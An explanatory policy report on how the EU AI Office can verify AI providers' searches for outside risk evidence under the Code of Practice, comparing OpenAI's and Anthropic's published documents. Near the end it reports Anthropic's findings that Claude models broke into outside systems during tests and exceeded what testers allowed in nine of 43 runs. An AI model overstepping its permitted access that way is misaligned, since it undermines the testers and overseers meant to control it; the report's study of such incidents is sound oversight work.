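# How the EU AI Office can check whether AI providers searched properly for outside evidence of risk

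## What outside evidence must providers of advanced AI models gather, and why does it need checking?

The European Union's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their own products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties, the broadest of which is to assess the large-scale risks that their models could create.

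A provider can learn about those risks by testing its own model. It can also find out what people outside the company already know, such as how hard biologists think it is to make a pathogen, which frauds criminals have tried with AI, and what a rival's model can do. The AI Office receives the test results in some detail, but it mostly learns about the search for outside evidence from a prose account written by the provider.

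### Which providers the duty binds

The extra duties apply to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the law presumes, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class, but an open-source licence does not remove the model from it.

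Few companies are in this position. *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief by Soder and Prović (2025), reported that the drafters of the detailed rules expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time, while about 33 models were already over the threshold in July 2025. The brief treats this as a discrepancy, but it is smaller than it looks because one company can have several models over the threshold.

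Article 55 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, gives these providers four additional duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights.

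The legal basis for any search for outside evidence is the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That duty is set out in a single sentence, which does not mention literature reviews, experts or past incidents.

### A voluntary code under a binding duty

The detail comes from a code of practice because, as Soder and Prović explain, the European standards bodies that would normally write it can take years, and the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments. The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, the one on safety and security (the Code, for short), concerns models with systemic risk.

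The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time, but the duty in Article 55 applies either way. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those who do not must show "alternative adequate means". Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code. A provider that has not signed has to report its measures and explain why they are enough, and it may face more requests for information. It can do this through, for instance, a gap analysis that compares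 its measures with the Code's, so the Code serves as a benchmark for non-signatories too.

No law obliges a company to read a paper or interview a virologist. The European Commission states that the Code "does not impose obligations". A signatory that skips the search has broken its own commitment and lost its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act. It has also broken the Act if it did not assess its risks adequately in some other way. Even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's statement of objectives. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, once there is one, will be legally presumed to conform, but following the Code does not create that presumption.

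### What Measure 3.1 commits a signatory to do

The passage on outside evidence is Measure 3.1 of the Code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, begin it with a flat commitment: signatories "will gather model-independent information relevant to the systemic risk". In the glossary this means data, research and other knowledge that does not belong to any one model and can help a provider assess and mitigate the risks of several. "External evidence" is a plainer name for it. The measure then lists eight example methods:

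- web searches, including the techniques of open-source intelligence
- literature reviews
- market analyses, for example of what other models on the market can do
- reviews of training data, for example for signs that someone has poisoned or tampered with it
- reviews of historical incident data and incident databases
- forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power or gains in algorithmic efficiency
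- expert interviews or panels
- interviews with lay people, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research, for example on how models affect vulnerable groups

The evidence must come from outside the model's test results, but not always from outside the company. A review of training data, for example, happens entirely in-house. It also fits the definition badly, since a model's training data seems very closely tied to that model. Perhaps the drafters were thinking that the same data is often used to train several models.

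None of the eight methods is compulsory, because the list opens with "such as" and has "and/or" between its last two items. Under the glossary, a list that follows "including" is a minimum, so if the drafters had used that word, a signatory would have found it much harder to leave out a method. As the text stands, a company that used only web searches for a particular risk could comply with Measure 3.1, provided that web searches were enough for that risk.

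Signatories are to search "with varying degrees of breadth and depth appropriate for the systemic risk". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A search too shallow to inform anybody about the risk fails this standard, but the standard sets no numerical thresholds or fixed procedure.

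The neighbouring measures are stricter than Measure 3.1. They commit signatories to "at least state-of-the-art" methods for model evaluations (the provider's tests of what its model can do), risk modelling and risk estimation, and Measure 3.1 does not include that phrase. The Code also defines a quality standard for model evaluations, with separate tests for whether the results are accurate, whether they carry over to the real world and whether other people can reproduce them. It has no equivalent for a search. A recital narrows the gap somewhat, because signatories recognise in it that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. On that reading, a company would struggle to argue that a few hours of browsing was appropriate for the risk of biological attack. But that argument rests on a recital, and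 the Office would have to supply its own account of what a state-of-the-art literature search looks like.

The standard is also circular, because the depth of the search depends on how serious the risk is, and providers rely partly on the search to learn how serious the risk is. A company that expects little danger searches lightly, finds little, and can then cite the result as proof that a light search was appropriate. The Code offers two partial remedies. The steps of risk analysis "may need to be implemented recursively", so an early finding can lead to a more thorough search. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where scientific data are too limited or too poor for a complete assessment. Neither remedy helps if the first search was too shallow to find signs of the risk.

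Under the definition, external evidence can serve several models, so a provider can reuse it. The Code also expressly exempts signatories from duplicating assessments that are still appropriate. This is sensible, since repeating the same review of the history of chemical weapons for every release would help nobody. But a review of anything that concerns AI capabilities can be out of date within months, so anyone checking a search needs to look at its date as well as its scope.

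### Where the evidence is supposed to go

The Code expects providers to use what they find in five later steps, and the Office can check the search against those steps.

Providers must first consider outside evidence during risk identification (Measure 2.1), when they list the risks that their model might pose. Every list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Outside evidence therefore matters most for other risks, such as the Code's examples of risks to public mental health, democratic processes and economic security. Suppose that psychiatrists have begun to publish case reports about heavy chatbot users. A provider that never looked for such reports could leave the risk to mental health off its list, and later steps would then miss it because they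 cover only listed risks.

External evidence "will" then inform the design of the model evaluations (Measure 3.2). In a hypothetical case, interviews with virologists suggest that the hard part of growing a dangerous virus is fixing failed experiments, and that written knowledge is fairly easy to find. A quiz on textbook virology would then measure the wrong thing, and the provider ought to test whether its model can diagnose a failed experiment. The search for evidence deserves as much attention as the tests because a test covers only what its designers thought to include.

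In risk modelling (Measure 3.3), the provider works out how harm could come about. In risk estimation (Measure 3.4), it estimates the probability and severity of that harm, which it can express as a number, a range or a label such as "moderate". In both steps, signatories must take into account at least the information they have gathered. Estimation depends especially on outside evidence, because a provider cannot tell from a test score alone how many people want to carry out an attack, how often past attempts failed or how much damage they did.

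The provider's last step is to decide whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1), and the release of the model depends on this decision. Evidence constrains this step the least. For each risk, the provider normally sets "tiers", which it must define in terms of model capabilities and which may also draw on risk estimates. It can therefore define a tier as a test score and base its decision on its model scoring below that. It must still take into account the information from the earlier steps and leave a safety margin for uncertainties, such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Both requirements leave the provider a lot of discretion. A provider that reads a finding, disagrees with it and moves on can still have taken it into account, and sometimes that is the right thing to do.

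### Why two very different searches can look the same

A provider could truthfully write "We reviewed the scientific literature, consulted domain experts and considered known incidents" in its report to the AI Office after four months' work, thirty interviews and a redesigned set of tests, or after a single day. The Model Report, which signatories give the Office by the time a model reaches the market, has detailed requirements for model evaluations but no separate item for the search for outside evidence.

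*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that the present rules leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and how they communicate them to the Office. It also finds that evaluations are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Code is comparatively specific about biological evaluations, so these problems should be worse for searches, for which it prescribes no format.

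Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the problem lies in the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers make these choices, and she argues that nothing compels them to disclose them as decisions. That is a little too strong for signatories, who commit to keep track of key decisions and show them to the Office on request. But the Office has to ask, and it has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When to stop searching for outside evidence is the sort of choice Martino Lena describes, and a finished report rarely shows it.

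A bland paragraph can cover at least four different failures, and they call for different kinds of checking.

The most obvious failure is not searching at all. At a large AI company, this probably means that staff wrote down what they already believed and called it a review, and seldom that nobody knew anything. This breaches Measure 3.1, because the scope of the search is flexible but the commitment to search for and gather information has no exceptions.

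A narrow search is harder to condemn than no search at all. The provider may have looked only at papers in English, only at its own researchers' work, or only among experts it already pays. Its records may be complete and honest, and its staff may sincerely believe that they covered the field. The company's files won't reveal the gap, because they can't list what the company never found, so a reviewer has to know or find out what else exists. Much of the relevant material is public, so the reviewer can search it without the provider's help, an advantage the Office lacks with model evaluations. This applies to published papers and open incident databases, but much less to expert interviews.

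A provider may search thoroughly but report the results selectively. For example, it might find three studies that pointed to danger and five that did not, then describe only the five, leaving the Office unaware of the other three. To detect this, a reviewer would have to compare the report with the provider's working files. No report can describe everything its authors read, so the test has to be whether the omitted material would have changed the overall assessment of risk.

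The remaining failure is to search well and not use the results. The provider commissions a careful review, files it, describes it accurately and carries on with the tests it had already designed. This satisfies Measure 3.1 but may breach the later measures, which require the evidence to inform the tests, the estimate and the decision. Such a breach is hard to prove, because a sound plan often needs no change even when the evidence is good. A reviewer can reasonably expect some record that somebody considered the findings, and a reason for leaving the plan unchanged.

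Discouraging one of these failures can also encourage another. For example, a company that must explain what it did about every worrying study it found has some reason to search less thoroughly.

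## What must a provider record about its search, and what may it leave out?

To tell a thorough search from a thin one, a reviewer needs to know what the provider looked at and what it set aside. Signatories describe their risk assessments in several documents, which the AI Office sees at different times. The Framework, a provider's standing document on how it manages systemic risk, describes its assessment processes in general terms. The Model Report covers a particular model. Providers also keep internal records, which the Office sees only if it asks. None of the rules on what goes into these documents explicitly mentions outside evidence.

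### Tests and searches in the Model Report

Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, signatories report their risk analysis with all the results of every model evaluation relevant to understanding the risks. They also describe how they ran each test, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they did to bring out the model's full abilities. They attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and must supply more if the Office asks. Because the samples are random, a reader can check the company's interpretation against material the company did not pick.

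Signatories have no comparable duty to document their search for outside evidence. They need not describe how they searched, attach five random papers they rejected, or report how much time anyone had to read the evidence, although they must describe the resources they gave their testers. Measure 7.3 cites by number the measures on risk identification, modelling and estimation, but not Measure 3.1, which contains the duty to search.

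The closest requirement is to describe how the signatory identified risks beyond the four compulsory ones. That process must take outside evidence into account, so an accurate description would normally mention that evidence. The requirement doesn't cover biological attacks and the other compulsory risks, because signatories put those on the list automatically.

### A broader reading of the same measure

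A reviewer can argue that the search belongs in the Model Report anyway. Measure 7.3 has signatories describe the results of their risk identification and analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them". Gathering outside evidence is the first of the five elements of risk analysis in Commitment 3, so what the search found is a result of the analysis. The specific items in Measure 7.3 follow the word "including", so they are a minimum, and a signatory cannot leave out outside evidence merely because it is not listed. In a recital, signatories also accept that they should interpret the text in light of its purpose, which supports this reading.

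The argument is sound as far as findings go. Suppose a provider rates the risk of AI-assisted fraud as moderate because police data suggest that most attempts fail. Readers cannot understand that rating without knowing about the police data, so the report should include the data and roughly where they came from. It should also include evidence that the risk is higher. A provider that reports only the reassuring studies has left out information relevant to understanding its estimate, and on the broader reading it has breached Measure 7.3. Prohibiting this selective reporting is probably the most useful effect of that reading.

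It guarantees much less information about method. Elsewhere, the drafters asked signatories to describe a "process" or "how the evaluations were conducted", but they used neither phrase for the search. A company's lawyer would rely heavily on that difference to argue that signatories need not describe how they searched. The glossary only partly answers this argument. An open list can contain further items, but the provider is the first to decide which ones. Another recital says that the level of detail in reporting should be proportionate to the risk, so a provider that searched lightly and concluded that the risk was small has a reason to write little about the search.

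A signatory probably has to report the outside findings that shaped its estimate, including contrary ones, and identify their sources well enough for a reader to trace them. It probably does not have to report its search terms, its search dates or the studies it read and thought irrelevant. There may be an exception when the signatory relies on having found no evidence. A reader can't assess a claim such as "We found no evidence that criminals use models this way" without knowing where the signatory looked, so the search method is then information relevant to understanding the result.

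Measure 7.2 also requires the signatory to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification depends on a fact outside the model, such as the rarity of a certain laboratory skill, a careful report would list a change in that fact among the conditions. If every condition in a report concerns the model's own test scores, outside evidence probably played little part in the decision to accept the risks.

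### The records a provider keeps in its own files

Measure 10.1 comes closest to requiring an audit trail, meaning dated records from which an outsider could reconstruct the search. Its first paragraph lists the documents that signatories "draw up and keep up-to-date" for the Office. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the model evaluations and the safety mitigations, but not of the search. Under a looser but broader later paragraph, signatories "keep track of" the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show on request that they follow the Code. If they rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one to comply, they also keep track of why they chose it.

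A literature search is a process within risk assessment, so the looser paragraph covers it. A signatory that cannot show the Office any record of how it searched has broken this measure, however good its Model Report. It is less clear how detailed the record must be, partly because the glossary does not define "key decisions". Relying on a literature review alone for a severe risk, without consulting any experts, seems to be a key decision. The person searching probably wouldn't see stopping after the second database as one. Disregarding an inconvenient study could be a key decision or not, and the provider decides which without anyone outside observing.

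Signatories need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. This is reasonable because the records of a search are spread across emails, shared folders and calendars, and copying them all into a central file would take time that staff could spend reading. But somebody may then write the account of a search months later, knowing what the Office hopes to see. By then the databases hold more papers, and people have forgotten why they put one aside. A recital explains that information about serious incidents should be recorded in advance because it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. The same reasoning applies to searches, but the Code does not extend it to them.

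The Framework can make up for some of this. If a company writes there that it will review the literature on every identified risk, its regular Framework assessment, due at least every 12 months, must cover any failure to do so and the reasons for it. Signatories send the Office the Framework and its updates but not the assessment, so the Office would have to ask for it.

#### Does the ten-year rule cover search records?

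Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep documentation for at least ten years after they place the model on the market, but this duty probably does not cover search records. The retention sentence comes between the list of formal documents and the looser paragraph that opens with "Further". "Documentation" would also be an odd word for records that a company may keep in different places until someone asks for them.

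According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, Measure 10.1 covers the documentation that Annex XI, Section 2 of the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk. The item on how a model's software components "build or feed into each other" comes from that section, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites. The legal background therefore also suggests that the formal documents are the file the Act requires, and that the ten years are the period for keeping it.

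Search records most likely have no fixed retention period. The drafters were explicit when they wanted everything preserved, requiring signatories to keep all the relevant information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years. On the other hand, Commitment 10 presents the whole measure as documentation of how signatories implement the Code, and records that exist to prove compliance are useless if a company can delete them a week after release. A signatory has to be able to produce its search records on request, which should rule out deleting them while the model is on sale. After that, a company could say that it no longer has them, and the Office would struggle to point to a breach.

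### Reports that outsiders write

An outside body that a company pays to gather evidence will usually write a report. Under Measure 7.4, signatories provide any available reports from independent evaluators who tested the model and from independent parties who reviewed its security. They also explain their choice of evaluator against the Code's qualification criteria, or justify not having one. The measure does not cover a university team's literature review or the minutes of an expert panel. A provider could therefore commission a review, dislike its conclusions and keep it private, constrained only by the general duty to report information relevant to understanding the results. The Office could ask to see the review only if it knew the review existed.

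### Old searches and new findings

A signatory may reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and in the Model Report it may refer to reports that the Office already has. It may also cover several models in one report if a reader could not understand the assessment of one without the others. It does not have to give the date of the search it relies on. A report from late 2026 could therefore cite one from early 2026 that rests on a search from 2024, and a reviewer would have to trace the reports back to learn how old the search was.

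Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include serious incidents with similar models and developments that suggest the assessment is materially inaccurate, so a new study could qualify. The signatory should complete the update within a reasonable time after it "becomes aware" of the grounds, but a company that stops reading research after release is less likely to learn of such a study. Continuous assessment after release consists of lighter tests, monitoring of the model in use, and information about serious incidents. It does not include a new literature search, although some of the suggested monitoring methods, such as watching public forums or supporting outside research, overlap with one.

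For its most capable models, a signatory also gives the Office an updated report at least every six months, with a dated changelog of what it altered and why. This duty does not apply if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as access to tools) have not changed since the last report, whatever has changed in the world. For example, if criminologists document a new type of AI-assisted fraud, a provider whose model has not changed has no six-monthly report to write. It updates only if it notices the finding and decides that its earlier case no longer holds.

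### What the Office and the public see

The Office receives Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. That exception could matter for evidence on nuclear or biological weapons, because governments classify some of it. An unredacted report can still be incomplete, since a company can choose to leave information out when writing it.

A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may also submit its full report up to 15 business days after the normal deadline, as long as it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not document the risk analysis. For the first three weeks after a release, the Office may therefore have the company's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

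The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report includes high-level descriptions of the results and mitigations but need not list the sources. That is a pity, because the people most likely to notice a missing study are its authors and their colleagues, who will see only the summary.

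Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may reduce the level of detail in their Model Reports as far as their size and capacity make necessary, but this does not reduce the search they must do. A start-up may therefore report the same work much more briefly than a large company would, so the Office will depend more on internal records when it checks small signatories.

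### What changed between the drafts

Across three public drafts and the final text, the drafters made the duty to search firmer and the duty to report on it weaker.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from November 2024, used the term "model-agnostic evidence" for outside evidence, which signatories would collect "using a wide range of methods". Their reports to the Office needed "sufficient scientific detail to allow for the independent assessment of the methods" behind the results and evidence. Signatories would also document "any additional evidence collected during risk assessments", which the Office could see on request. The report sent to the Office had to be the same one the company used internally when deciding on a release.

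The European Commission's second draft, from December 2024, changed the term to "model-independent evidence", meaning evidence that a provider can collect without access to a specific model. It included a potential key performance indicator (KPI), a figure for tracking compliance, based on the average number of forms of such evidence that a Model Report used for the highest risk tier. The target was two. The KPI was almost useless as a measure of quality, because a provider could have met the target with a web search and half a page of market analysis but not with a single excellent literature review. Its only merit was that evidence counted only if it appeared in the Model Report, where the Office could read it.

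Losing the KPI matters less than losing another line in the same draft, which required signatories to ensure before deploying a model that the evidence they had collected "is fully documented as part of a Model Report". They had to collect outside evidence too, so the Office would have received it without any argument over the word "including". The documentation also had to be detailed enough for the Office to assess the methods used, and there had to be "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the safety claims. After release, monitoring of the gravest risks included collecting more outside evidence. The final Code has none of these provisions, although the detailed justification under Measure 7.2 partly serves the same purpose as the chain of reasoning.

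The second draft removed the rule that the Office must receive the same report the company used internally. Some respondents had called the rule onerous and worried about its effect on internal decisions, because legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. Search records raise a similar worry, because if every note on an alarming paper might end up with a regulator, some companies will discourage staff from taking notes on such papers, or from reading them. This is a good reason to keep the required record short and routine.

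The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced "evidence" with "information", dropped the KPIs and, by its own account, "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. It is hard to see how they were sharpened for outside evidence, since they cover the results of risk assessment, the reasons for release and, in general terms, "relevant information". One of them would have helped, though, because it had signatories offer the Office clarifications on request, "including via further documentation or interviews". The second draft had a similar promise. A half-hour interview with the person responsible for reading the outside evidence would often settle whether the reading was done. The final Code contains no such commitment, so the Office has to rely on its legal powers.

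The search duty itself is stronger in the final Code, which drops the second draft's qualifier "where applicable". The final Code also adds web searches, reviews of training data and expert interviews to the example methods. It links the search to the design of the tests, which the second draft's measures on evidence collection did not do.

### A model record for one literature search

The first draft of the code of practice included an open question about what a standard documentation template might look like. The European Commission offers a form for the final code's transparency chapter, but there is none for searches under the safety chapter. The table below shows what such a form could contain, using an invented provider that wants to know whether chatbots can sway voters, as part of its work on harmful manipulation. "Implied" means that a signatory probably needs the item to meet a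 more general duty.

| Item | Invented entry | Status in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do conversations with chatbots change voting intentions more than ordinary campaign material does? | Implied. The information must be relevant to a particular systemic risk (Measure 3.1). |
| Sources | Two databases of published papers, one preprint server, and the reference lists of the papers kept | Implied. The search is a "process" (10.1), and sources that shaped the estimate belong in the Model Report on the broader reading of 7.3. |
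| Search strings | (chatbot OR "language model") AND (persuasion OR "attitude change") AND (vote OR election) | Omitted |
| Dates | Searched 2 to 6 March 2026, for work published since January 2022 | Omitted. Only updates to the Framework and the Model Report need a date. |
| Hits | 410 papers after removing duplicates, 38 read in full, 14 kept | Numbers omitted. Findings that bear on the estimate implied (7.3). |
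| Exclusions, with reasons | 372 on title and abstract. After full reading, 11 measured no change in attitudes, 9 tested only outdated models and 4 duplicated other studies. | Omitted for routine exclusions. Implied where one amounts to a key decision (10.1) or would alter how a reader understands the estimate (7.3). |
| Reader | A political psychologist on staff, with a second reader for the 38 full papers | Omitted. Signatories describe the resources of their testing teams only. |
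| Effect on the risk estimate | Severity raised from "moderate" to "high", and single-message tests replaced with long conversations | Estimate and its justification required (7.3). The search's contribution to them implied. |

Most of this takes little work. Databases can usually export the search string, the date and the list of hits, and whoever reads the papers has to decide what to exclude anyway. Writing down the reasons for exclusion takes longest, but a reviewer needs them most. In the invented example, a sceptical reviewer would first question the exclusion of the nine studies of outdated models. If those models shifted votes, newer ones probably do too, and the provider should have kept the studies as a lower bound on the effect. A signatory could follow the Code without recording that it had excluded them.

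## What do providers' published documents show about the outside evidence they used?

The document that OpenAI describes as the public summary of its Framework under the Code contains almost none of the entries in the form above. It discloses that OpenAI uses literature reviews, but not which literature OpenAI reviewed, when, or what it set aside. Anthropic gives more detail about how it reaches its conclusions, though much of that detail concerns its own models. The Code does not require either company to publish its search methods.

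### OpenAI's public Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the Code and a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 and said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI says that its risk assessments draw on tests of the model and on "model-independent information", for which it gives "external research and data" as an example. It also names consultation with experts, analyses of the market and reviews of the literature as sources. The assessments also draw on experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release and, "if applicable", investigations of serious incidents. The wording closely follows Measure 3.1 of the Code, but OpenAI clearly names only three of the measure's eight example methods. It does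 not mention web searches, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts or surveys of lay people. "External research and data" could cover some of these, and leaving them out does not breach the Code because none of the eight is compulsory.

Most of the passages on experts are conditional. When identifying risks, OpenAI takes feedback from academics, independent specialists, governments and industry bodies "where appropriate". It "may" ask outsiders to help assess a risk or judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. Their recommendations inform its case for release "as available and appropriate". A company could truthfully publish these sentences whether or not it had consulted any outside experts.

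Some of this vagueness is to be expected, since nobody would look in a Framework for the papers behind one model's risk estimate. But a standing document is a good place to describe a search procedure. OpenAI could have said, for example, that staff repeat the search on each risk every six months, or that two people screen the results. OpenAI is that specific about other procedures, such as publishing material changes to the Framework within 30 days.

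OpenAI's Framework covers the four categories of risk that the Code makes compulsory. It does not list any further risks that OpenAI's process may have identified. The only figures in its definition of systemic risk are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. These are examples, not limits, but they describe sudden disasters, so gradual harm to users' mental health would be easy to miss. OpenAI's staff may have read the psychiatric literature and decided that this risk did not belong on the list, or they may not have looked.

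Harmful manipulation is on the list, but OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to it. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories. It thinks monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than tests before release. OpenAI may be right about the tests, but that is a weaker reason for having no estimate, because a provider without a good test can still base an estimate on studies of persuasion or on what election authorities know about past influence campaigns. Outside evidence is probably most useful for this category, and the Framework mentions none that bears on it.

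Two of OpenAI's passages on weapons depend on facts that testing the model cannot supply. OpenAI places a model in the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Applying that tier requires knowing what a novice could do in 2021. OpenAI also says that nuclear weapons require significant expertise, much of it classified, and materials that are hard to obtain. It cites no source for this, but it says that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting and that it will consult national security specialists. This is one of the few places where a reader can see the limits of the company's evidence.

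OpenAI also says it could update a Model Report after, for example, further training, changes in how people use the model or how OpenAI integrates it into its systems, or a serious incident. New research by outsiders is not among its examples, but incidents elsewhere in the industry can affect its yearly review of the Framework.

### OpenAI's account of its practices under the Code

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the AI Office could begin to enforce the rules. The document describes how the company's work supports the Code. It mentions OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who help test its models; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; and collaborations with two government bodies that test AI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI presents nearly all of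 this as testing, shared safety research or work on evaluation standards. It does not describe a literature review, a study of past incidents or a forecast, and it mentions "external expert input" only in a list of topics that its frameworks cover.

The longest example in OpenAI's post concerns cybersecurity. Since May 2026, OpenAI has worked with EU and national cyber agencies and with operators of critical infrastructure, and has supplied them with its most advanced cyber models. These organisations know which attacks hospitals and power companies face, so they would be excellent sources on the risk of AI-assisted hacking. OpenAI describes them only as users of its models. It may well ask them what they see, but a post written for a general audience would not necessarily mention that.

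### Anthropic's risk reports and incident searches

Anthropic has also signed the Code. It published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) in August under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so the report is not the Model Report that the AI Office receives. It covers three threats: misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. These do not include large-scale cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, which the Code requires providers to assess.

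Anthropic sets out its case on misalignment as a series of numbered claims, so it is unusually easy to see what kind of evidence supports each one. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and its own alignment assessment. All of this evidence comes from inside the company, as one would expect for a claim about its own models. Outside evidence matters more to a later claim, that Anthropic has considered the right dangers, which it covers in about two pages.

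The biological threshold depends more heavily on outside evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic once set its threshold for novel weapons at AI that gave attackers significant help, but has since raised it to AI that can stand in for rare human experts. To apply the new threshold, the company has to know which expertise is scarce and what those experts contribute, and the best way to find out is to ask them or study how past weapons programmes fared. According to the same article, Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer register gains in capability. The company therefore has to rely more on other evidence.

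Anthropic also publishes evidence about misuse in its September 2026 threat report (Anthropic, 2026), which presents case studies of malicious operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas, including fraud, influence operations and biological misuse, but include only cases that the company detected and chose to describe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reprints a reply to a critic by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has strong biological safeguards because of worrying results in trials and because it had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. A reviewer would want to see this kind of connection between evidence and action, preferably in a risk report.

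The closest thing to a published search record is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic searched its own logs, which is easier to describe than a search of the world's literature, but the account shows that a company can publish where it looked, how it looked, what it found and what it first missed, with little apparent downside.

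Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) has a similar merit on a smaller scale. The company reports that its model went beyond what testers had allowed in nine of 43 test runs, and it discusses all nine.

Both companies keep more than one policy document. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a separate "frontier compliance framework" weaker than its main policy. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. A search procedure missing from the legal document may exist in the voluntary one, but it may not bind the company under the Code if it appears only there.

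A useful public source on Google and Meta is an outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR ran a pilot with Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

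| Published document | Evidence a reader can see | What a reader learns about how it was gathered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public Framework, May 2026 | Names literature reviews, market analyses and expert consultation as sources, and serious incidents "if applicable". Cites no study, names no individual expert and mentions no forecasts. | No search method, search dates or rejected evidence |
| OpenAI, account of its European practices, July 2026 | Outside testers, an industry body and two government institutes. No literature, past incidents or forecasts. | No search method, search dates or rejected evidence |
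| Anthropic, risk report, August 2026 | A claim-by-claim case on misalignment, with its main support from the company's own models and training | A section on redactions and a list of limitations |
| Anthropic, threat report, September 2026 | Case studies of misuse in seven areas | Period covered, and the team that found the cases |
| Anthropic, incident assessment, September 2026 | Four incidents involving its own models | Search scope, method, number of transcripts and an admitted miss |
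| METR, pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | An outsider's assessment of risk from internal AI agents | Assessment dates and a statement on redactions |

These documents serve different purposes, so the table cannot rank the companies. Nor can two companies represent all the signatories.

### What outside readers found

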